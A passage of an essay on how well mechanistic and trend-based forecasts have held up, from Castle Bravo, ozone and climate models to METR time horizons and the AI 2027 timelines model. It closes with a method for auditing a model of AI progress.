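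The designers understood nuclear physics as well as anyone alive and had strong reasons to be careful. The usual explanation for their mistake is that they left out one reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses easily, but supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, although fast neutrons make it produce tritium too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this explanation and uses the case as its main example of a model that failed because it was too narrow.

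That explanation is wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos computer codes and found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore checked with separate codes and got a similar answer. The old explanation was easy to believe because physicists knew very little about lithium-7 in 1954. Their estimate of how much tritium it makes rose more than sixfold between March and July of that year. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers may have used poor figures for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they say the true cause may never be known.

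The official explanation of the fallout was also challenged later. The government initially blamed a change in the wind, but the National Security Archive cites a later government study that attributes the heavy local fallout to the way the explosion threw up material from the reef.

So for decades, experts confidently blamed a failed forecast on a mechanism that was plausible but wrong. This is a reason to be wary when a modeller says that an old model failed for one known reason and that the new model has fixed it. Unless somebody has rerun the calculation with and without the supposed cause, as Bates and Chadwick did, the new model may still contain the original error.

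The physicists who studied the atmosphere and those who designed Bravo used much the same science to answer different questions. The designers needed a single figure for the yield, so every error in their inputs changed the answer. In the atmospheric study, an error of a factor of two would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 at 100 billion degrees but would hardly have mattered at the temperatures a bomb can produce in air.

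### The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. Their argument was short. CFCs don't react with anything in the lower atmosphere or dissolve in rain, so they drift upwards until they are high enough for ultraviolet light to break them apart. That releases chlorine (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃):

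Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could test these reactions in a laboratory. James Lovelock had also measured CFCs in the air and found roughly as much as industry had ever made, which suggested that nothing was removing them before they reached the stratosphere.

Chemists needed computer models with over a hundred reactions to predict how much ozone would disappear. The table shows estimates of the eventual global loss if industry kept releasing CFCs at a steady rate, taken from four reports by the US National Academy of Sciences.

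| Report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates moved because chemists kept measuring individual reactions and finding that the models used the wrong rates. In 1977, for example, a laboratory found that one reaction between nitrogen and hydrogen compounds was many times faster than the models assumed, and that correction alone accounted for much of the jump in 1979. Each reaction that modellers added made their models more realistic but also introduced another uncertain rate, so they were again trading lower bias for higher variance.

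In 1984, someone who trusted the newest and most detailed model would have concluded that ozone depletion was a minor problem. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted anything like it. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

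The models had included only reactions between gases. During the Antarctic winter, thin clouds of ice and acid form in the stratosphere, and chlorine compounds that are harmless as gases react on the surfaces of the cloud particles. This releases chlorine in a form that splits apart when sunlight returns in spring. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, and aircraft flights in 1987 found high levels of chlorine monoxide (the ClO above) exactly where ozone was low.

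Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but neither they nor anyone with a bigger model foresaw where most of the damage would appear. Their short argument survived each revision because it depended on chlorine reaching the stratosphere and doing net damage there, not on the exact speed of every reaction. For the same reason, it couldn't show whether the loss would be 2% or 16%. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on the direction of the effect and a rough idea of its size. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production while scientists were still confirming what had caused the ozone hole.

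The missing reactions made the danger worse than predicted, as omissions had in the early reactor studies. This isn't always the case, since the 1979 report probably overstated the danger. A modeller who knows that something is missing usually can't tell whether including it would raise or lower the estimate.

### Global warming

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth gives off. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British engineer, got about 2°C. Both made their estimates long before there were computer models of the climate, and both were within a factor of two of the current best estimate, about 3°C.

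In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a computer to calculate how heat moves up and down through a column of air, and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause 2.4°C of warming. Five years later the meteorologist John Sawyer combined their figure with an expected 25% increase in carbon dioxide by 2000. He took a quarter of 2.4°C and forecast 0.6°C of warming by the end of the century, close to the roughly 0.5°C that occurred.

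When Sawyer wrote, the average global temperature had been flat or falling slightly for about thirty years. The two usual baselines, assuming no change and extending the recent trend, would both have missed the roughly 1°C of warming between 1970 and 2020. Sawyer could do better because he knew that a factor that hadn't changed much before was about to change, and he had a tested reason to think that it affects temperature.

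*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues, compared 17 climate-model forecasts of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Forecasters had to predict what people would emit as well as how the climate would respond. When Hausfather and his colleagues corrected for the emissions and other influences that actually occurred, 14 of the 17 forecasts matched. Forecasts from causal models of AI progress also depend on predicting both the inputs, such as computing power, and their effect.

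In one of the best-known forecasting misses, James Hansen's team at NASA published a middle scenario in 1988 with about 50% more warming than occurred. Most of the excess came from overestimating two other sources of warming, methane and the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol restricted. The team's model of the atmosphere was better than the forecast suggests. But the forecast was still too high for anyone who had to plan around it in 1988, so it's fair to report both how accurate the forecast was and how accurate the model is when given the actual gas levels.

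Green and Armstrong, whose tally of simple and complex methods appeared earlier, took the opposite view of climate forecasts. In a 2009 paper with the astrophysicist Willie Soon, they recommended forecasting no change in global temperature. When they tested that rule on records from 1850 to 2007, its forecasts for twenty years ahead had an average error of only 0.18°C. They then tested a warming rate of 0.03°C a year, taken from a 1992 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on the period from 1851 to 1975. Its errors were more than seven times as large as those of the no-change rule.

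The second test is unfair. The Panel derived 0.03°C a year for a future of rapidly growing emissions, but Green, Armstrong and Soon applied it to the period from 1851 to 1975, when carbon dioxide rose by only about a sixth. A climate model given the true figures for those years would have predicted much less warming. Their own rule has done badly since. Recent years have been, on average, almost half a degree warmer than the years just before their paper.

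In climate science, however, more detail has not always helped. In 1979 a committee led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming. More than thirty years later, in 2013, the Panel gave the same range, even though the models had become far more detailed. It narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C in 2021, largely by combining several kinds of evidence. Detailed models are indispensable for questions such as where rain will fall, but Sawyer's multiplication already included most of what mattered for the global average.

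### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a safety report calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord and his co-authors point out that this is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Their formula for the overall risk has the same form as Sempere's rule for doubtful models. With X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, it is

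P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the formula gives

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. The calculation could have produced a far smaller number without changing the answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. With the same two guesses, the overall risk would still be one in a million.

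Error rates in other careful work suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a reasonable estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the leading journals do. Hospital staff, who know that mistakes can kill, get between 1% and 2% of drug doses wrong. Physicists writing a safety report do different work, but we would need a good reason to believe that they are thousands of times more reliable.

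An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. An error of calculation destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues' example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He calculated from the rate at which the Earth loses heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion. They attribute the error to radioactivity, a source of heat unknown in Kelvin's day. This familiar explanation is mistaken, as is the familiar one for Castle Bravo. In 2007 the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter showed that adding radioactivity would hardly have changed Kelvin's answer. His real mistake was to assume that heat moves through a rigid interior, when the hot rock inside the Earth slowly circulates. An engineer called John Perry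 had pointed this out to Kelvin in 1895.

The least reliable number in the formula is the risk if the argument fails. The table holds the calculated risk at one in a billion and varies the two guesses.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
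| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Nobody has data for the middle column, so a critic can get almost any answer by choosing the values in it. One way to limit this is to count an argument as flawed only if the flaw would overturn its conclusion. The reaction that Konopinski and his colleagues left out would not count as a flaw. Another is to ask whether anyone has proposed a way for the disaster to happen. Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than holding on to it.

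The safety case for an American particle collider shows how easily an argument can contain errors. Before the machine opened in 2000, some people worried that it might create a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One team of physicists argued that the yearly risk was below two in a billion, because stars have survived billions of years of bombardment by natural particles called cosmic rays. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

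Kent found a mistake in the team's claim that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk was two in a billion per year, which adds up to 100% over that period, so their calculation could not rule out that the collider would almost certainly destroy the Earth in that time. The true risk may well have been zero. Whether such a limit is low enough depends on the stakes. Kent calculates that the team's limit for the ten years the machine was due to run was consistent with an expected 120 deaths.

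In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed another gap in the safety argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival, but nobody could have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. When they corrected for this, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed the flaw for five years while the machine was running, but fixing it strengthened the case for safety.

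The best remedy for a possible flaw is a second argument that doesn't share it, so it is worth checking closely whether the two are independent. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, both are flawed only one time in a million. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed, adding the second argument lowers the overall risk from one in a million to about two in a billion. If the second argument is flawed one time in ten when the first is, perhaps because the same people wrote both, the overall risk is about one in ten million.

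Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano structured the later black-hole assessment for CERN this way. They argued first that any tiny black hole would evaporate. If that was wrong, those produced by cosmic rays should have kept their electric charge and stopped inside the Earth long ago. Even if both arguments failed, black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

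The formula has much less effect on larger risks. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw could raise the hundred-parameter model's estimate from 1 in 200 (0.5%) to at most about 0.6%. The chance of a flaw would have to be much larger to matter, and anyone should assume it is much larger for a model of AI catastrophe that nobody has been able to test.

### What the better forecasts had in common

| Forecast | Were the main laws tested elsewhere? | What kind of claim? | Was there an independent check? | Result |
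|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb will not ignite the air | Yes | A bound, from exaggerated assumptions | Yes, the stars and later measurements | Correct |
| Castle Bravo will yield 6–7 megatons | Partly | A single figure | None known to have caught the error | Less than half the true yield |
| CFCs will destroy ozone | Yes | A direction | Yes, Lovelock's measurements | Correct |
| CFCs will destroy 2–4% of ozone | Partly | A narrow range | Models that shared the same gap | Missed the Antarctic hole |
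| Carbon dioxide will warm the world by about 0.6°C by 2000 | Yes | A single figure | Yes, several separate calculations | Close |

The successful forecasters relied on laws that people had already tested many times for other purposes. Physicists had measured how matter radiates when hot, and chemists had measured how chlorine attacks ozone. But a well-tested law isn't sufficient. The law of heat flow that Kelvin used was also correct, but he applied it to an Earth that didn't meet its assumptions. A reader should ask both whether the laws have been tested and whether they apply to the new case.

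Forecasts of a bound or a direction held up better than exact figures because they can tolerate errors in the inputs. Sawyer's forecast is an exception, helped by the way global temperature averages out many local details. A modeller who only needs to know whether a risk is above some threshold can often set every uncertain input to an unfavourable value and check the result. The test is useful if the risk still stays below the threshold, but the modeller learns little if it rises above, as NASA found when cautious failure rates made the Moon landings look hopeless.

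Independent checks are the hardest of these for an outsider to judge. Several ozone models agreed in 1984 because they all left out the same clouds. The stars were a much better check on the atmosphere calculation, because an error in the estimated fusion rate could not have kept them from burning up.

All these cases are famous because they are dramatic or instructive. Nobody has listed every forecast of a new danger derived from a mechanism and counted how many came true. Less famous examples look worse. In the early 1970s, chemists warned that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would destroy much of the ozone layer. By the end of the decade their models showed a slight increase in ozone instead, and later models showed a loss again. Even the predicted direction of the change was unstable, although the chemists used the same kind of model and many of the same reactions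 as in the CFC forecasts. In 1991 Carl Sagan and others warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt harvests across Asia. The smoke stayed lower than they feared, and the effects were mostly local.

The sample is also biased in a way that historical research cannot correct, because it excludes any error that would have left no survivors. The physicists who calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere could appear in it only if they were right.

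## Choosing between a trend line and a causal model of AI progress

A forecast of how fast AI will improve can be tested within months, whereas a forecast of extinction can't be tested at all. Since early 2025, some forecasters have extended a trend line through one set of measurements, while others have put the same measurements into a detailed model of how AI companies make progress. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a simple forecast of AI and an elaborate one.

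### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurements come from METR, the testing group that featured in the 2023 experiment with sceptics and worried experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed describing an AI system by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works on it.

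METR now uses 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

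Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the probability of success is one half when t equals h, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). If β is 1, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio in mid-2025, and the 99% horizon is h/99. A system with a five-hour 50% horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three minutes or less.

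The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

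A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any five-hour job. The people METR times are new to each problem, so a regular employee would often be quicker. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, and AI does worse on messier tasks.

### The choices in a straight line

Exponential growth means that the horizon doubles in a fixed time D, so after time t it is

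H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the starting value. METR (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. Claude Opus 4.5 started from 320 minutes in late November 2025, and the end of 2026 was then about 402 days away, or 2.05 doublings. Since 2^2.05 is about 4.1, the forecast for the end of 2026 is a little over 1,300 minutes, or 22 hours.

Starting the trend line in 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, while starting it in 2024 gives 89 days. The next table shows the doubling time for each start date and when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

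| Trend starts in | Doubling time | End of 2026 | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 124 hours | February 2027 | December 2027 |

All three forecasters could say they had just extended METR's trend, yet the two who disagree most are two and a half years apart in the last column. The argument over the start date is about whether the process changed around 2024. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. AI is easier to train in those subjects because companies can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

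The choice of scale matters even more than the start date. A straight line through the raw minutes from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 rises by about ten minutes a month and gives only 7.5 hours for the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated well above that within three months. In March 2025, METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line through the raw times or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR has never fitted a curve that levels off, because there has been no sign of this happening and the height of the ceiling would be close to a guess.

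Errors in the horizons themselves change the forecast less. If every horizon is wrong by a factor of f, the forecast date shifts by D × log₂ f, where D is the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would shift the date by about five months at a doubling time of 131 days. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. By the same formula, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the forecast date by about two doublings, or nearly nine months.

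It's less clear that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range mainly in 2024 and early 2025, which may explain some of the steepness of a trend line that begins in 2024. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that no known scale measures ability in equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature, so whether progress looks "exponential" depends on the test as much as on the AI.

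Forecasters had mixed results with these trends. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, a bit above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In 2025, however, departing from the trend would have been a mistake. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls fairly compelling arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. When GPT-5 came out that month, METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

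The test is also becoming less useful as models improve. Only 31 of METR's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and people have been timed on just five of those. Correcting a single modelling mistake lowered METR's estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and all three forecasts for the end of 2026 in the table are above that, so this set of tasks can't be used to tell which of them was right.

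### Biological anchors

Causal models of AI progress are older than METR's graph. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the best known one in 2020 to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such system existed, so she based her estimate of the computation needed for training on living things.

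Cotra's lowest estimate assumed that training would take as much computation as a human brain does in childhood and early adulthood. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹, covered all the computation done by nervous systems over the whole of evolution. The four estimates in between were based on the size of the genome or on training a network with about the brain's computing power on tasks of different lengths. Cotra gave each estimate a weight, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median was about 2050, which she brought forward to 2040 in 2022.

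The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the answer depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra had to set by judgment. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. Defenders of the model could reply that its reliance on biology was at least explicit, and that a reader who distrusted one anchor could set its weight to zero.

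One of the ordinary trends in the model also turned out to be a serious problem, which a user who argued only about evolution and the genome would have missed. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that for language models the halving time had been about eight months. Over five years, Cotra's rate would reduce the computation needed to about a quarter, while the faster rate would reduce it to less than a hundredth.

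### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. They have since added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, so a reader who takes the story's date as the forecast has misread it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they faced a trade-off, because a vague story is more likely to come true but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The lower probability of a detailed story is another instance of the conjunction rule.

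The forecast came from a separate computer model that estimated when companies would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of their best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon. Its main inputs were the current horizon (about 15 minutes), the current doubling time, and the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Another version started from the date when AI would match strong humans on a set of research problems, then added time for the gaps between those problems and real work, such as handling much larger programs. The modellers gave a range for each input and ran a Monte Carlo simulation.

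They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Besides ordinary exponential growth, they gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. This small change has a drastic effect. If the first doubling takes D, then k doublings take

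D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(k−1)) = 10D(1 − 0.9^k)

This never exceeds 10D, however large k gets, so with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a working year from two starting points.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
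| 15 seconds | 85 months | 39 months |

On the second curve, starting with an AI sixty times less capable delays the predicted arrival by only five months. The measured horizon has the best data of any part of the model, but it barely affects the predicted date.

The model also assumed that AI would speed up research more as it got closer to being a superhuman coder. With all this included, the model's median was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected that the model had left out some causes of delay.

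### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of the model, much of it about the accelerating curve. With median inputs, the horizon would at one stage grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company can't add much computing power, data or staff in five weeks, and another part of the model already accounted for the extra help from AI, so titotal asked what could cause such a jump. He suspected that the modellers had counted some of the acceleration twice.

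Another problem with the speed-up was that, extrapolated backwards, it implied that past AI progress was much slower than it really was. One reader suggested a simple fix, which was to model progress as the sum of a human-driven part and an AI-driven part, and let only the AI-driven part grow exponentially. The AI-driven part is then close to zero in the past, while the human-driven part remains.

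titotal also noticed that a graph the team had shared to show how well the forecast was doing used a curve that the model had not produced. His most general point was that METR's measurements could not identify the right curve at all. He drew six curves through them, each with its own story about what drives AI progress. They fitted the past about equally well and gave very different futures.

METR's later figures have the same ambiguity. Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days are roughly what we would expect if each doubling were a bit quicker than the last, or if growth had switched once, in 2024, from one steady rate to a faster one. The first explanation implies a much earlier date for the working-year horizon than the second, and another year of data might still not show which is right.

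Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them. They denied that the mistakes undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. A reader replied that being the least bad forecast available doesn't justify relying on it, and that modellers who choose a curve and then set its inputs by intuition "might as well draw the graph by hand". Lifland agreed that the number of adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the model, but said building it had changed his mind. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to 2028 largely because of it.

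The blogger Dynomight sketched extrapolations by eye as a deliberately simple alternative. A sketch like that makes its author's judgment obvious, whereas a simulation with the same judgment in its inputs can look like a measurement. However, nobody can check a sketch for errors such as a double-counted speed-up. titotal could find the flaws in the AI 2027 model because its makers had written it down and published its code. But publishing a model only helps if somebody checks it, and this one had been public for more than two months when titotal's critique appeared.

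titotal's own advice was to make plans that don't depend on a date. Another reader answered that anyone so uncertain should take 2027 seriously too, and that being unprepared for fast progress is also a plan that can go badly wrong. The two views are compatible, since a plan that works whatever the date has to work if AI arrives early.

### How AI 2027 has scored

Most long-range scenarios are too vague to grade, but AI 2027 contained many dated figures. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario, and finds that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

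The accuracy of the scenario's detailed predictions varied a lot. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, rather than in June as predicted.

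The headline figure also depends on how the graders average. They averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%, but a plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. That choice is reasonable, but they were grading their own predictions and had not set a rule in advance. Progress on the time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which superhuman coders arrive in early 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace in the misdrawn graph.

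In August 2026 the team put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. They had dropped some outdated predictions, so the two gradings aren't strictly comparable. They had also forecast that China's government would try to merge its AI projects in 2026, but they saw no sign of it.

A score of 65% doesn't show whether a simpler method would have done better, but the time horizon allows a rough comparison. In March 2025 the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Extending that to late November at METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months gives a little over two and a half hours. The faster trend since 2024, which AI 2027 also cited, doubled about every four months and gives 4.7 hours. The actual figure, for Claude Opus 4.5, was 5.3 hours. A forecaster using only a starting horizon and the recent doubling time could therefore have matched the elaborate model's performance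 on this measure, though the long-run trend would have given a forecast only half as high as the actual figure.

### New inputs and moving medians

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates a feedback loop. More computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which speeds up programming and helps choose experiments, leading to still better algorithms. The model's first milestone, the automated coder, is reached when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

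The loop was more carefully built than the old model, but it still relied on METR's time horizon to set how capable an automated coder would have to be. Lifland and his colleagues came to consider this a huge weakness. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people still disagreed about whether the curve accelerates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the team now prefers, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers.

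All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him a little more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he supplied the inputs for each method himself. The team admits that a wish to confirm existing views could have influenced their choices, although they tried to make them before looking at the results. Models can also agree and still be wrong, as the ozone models of 1984 were.

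His medians have moved in both directions since the scenario came out.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

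The milestones are harder from January 2026 onwards, so the shift back towards earlier dates is larger than the difference in years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Lifland's forecast for the automated coder moved earlier by a similar amount that spring. It is reasonable to revise a forecast on new evidence, and these medians always came with wide ranges, but someone who planned around the January figure would have had to redo their plans within three months.

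The latest change came from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR is uncertain about this figure and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. By November, Lifland's old decision to override the model's date of December 2028 with 2030 was looking wrong, though in August he had thought it was looking right.

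Eleven days later, Naam (2026) argued the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on the real research tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At 80% reliability, extrapolations of METR's trend gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

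A fixed gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, real work would lag the benchmark by only about 1.8 years. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied, though four months is a short time from which to judge a growth rate. If the slower growth continues, the benchmark overstates the rate of progress on real work as well as its level, and both the trend line and any model built on it will give dates that are too early.

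### What the record supports

So far, neither approach has clearly forecast better. The best causal argument in early 2025 implied a jump that didn't happen, and the long-run trend line was too low for the end of 2025 and the start of 2026. The forecasters who did well in 2025 had assumed a doubling time of around four months. It mattered much less whether they put that number into a two-input formula or a simulation.

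The trend line and these models also can't serve as independent checks on each other, because both relied on METR's tasks and a flaw in those tasks would affect both. Evidence from outside the benchmark, such as revenue or the companies' records of real work, comes closest to an independent check, as the stars did for the atmosphere calculation. Those two sources currently support different conclusions.

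The causal model does help with questions about changed conditions. When the graders applied their 65% to the rest of the scenario, they got a takeoff, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence, that ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then used the AI Futures Model to allow for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. A trend line can't account for the slowdown, since it assumes that everything behind past growth will continue as before. Forecasters can also use the model to estimate the effect of a legal limit on computing power.

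None of this reveals much about danger. AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings written from roughly the same premises, one disastrous and the other more hopeful. The events are the same until the endings split, so both versions would score the same on their predictions for 2025 and 2026.

### Auditing a model of AI progress

A reader can find out fairly quickly how much of a model's detail matters. The first job is to change one input at a time, within the range its makers consider plausible, and see how far the answer moves. The AI Futures Project made this easy in August 2026 by publishing a short version of its uplift method, which gives results similar to the full model's. If AI makes programmers U times as fast, the short version assumes that U − 1 doubles in a fixed time D. The time until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder, U*, is then

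D × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That makes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time, using other figures the team mentions.

| Change | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
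| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
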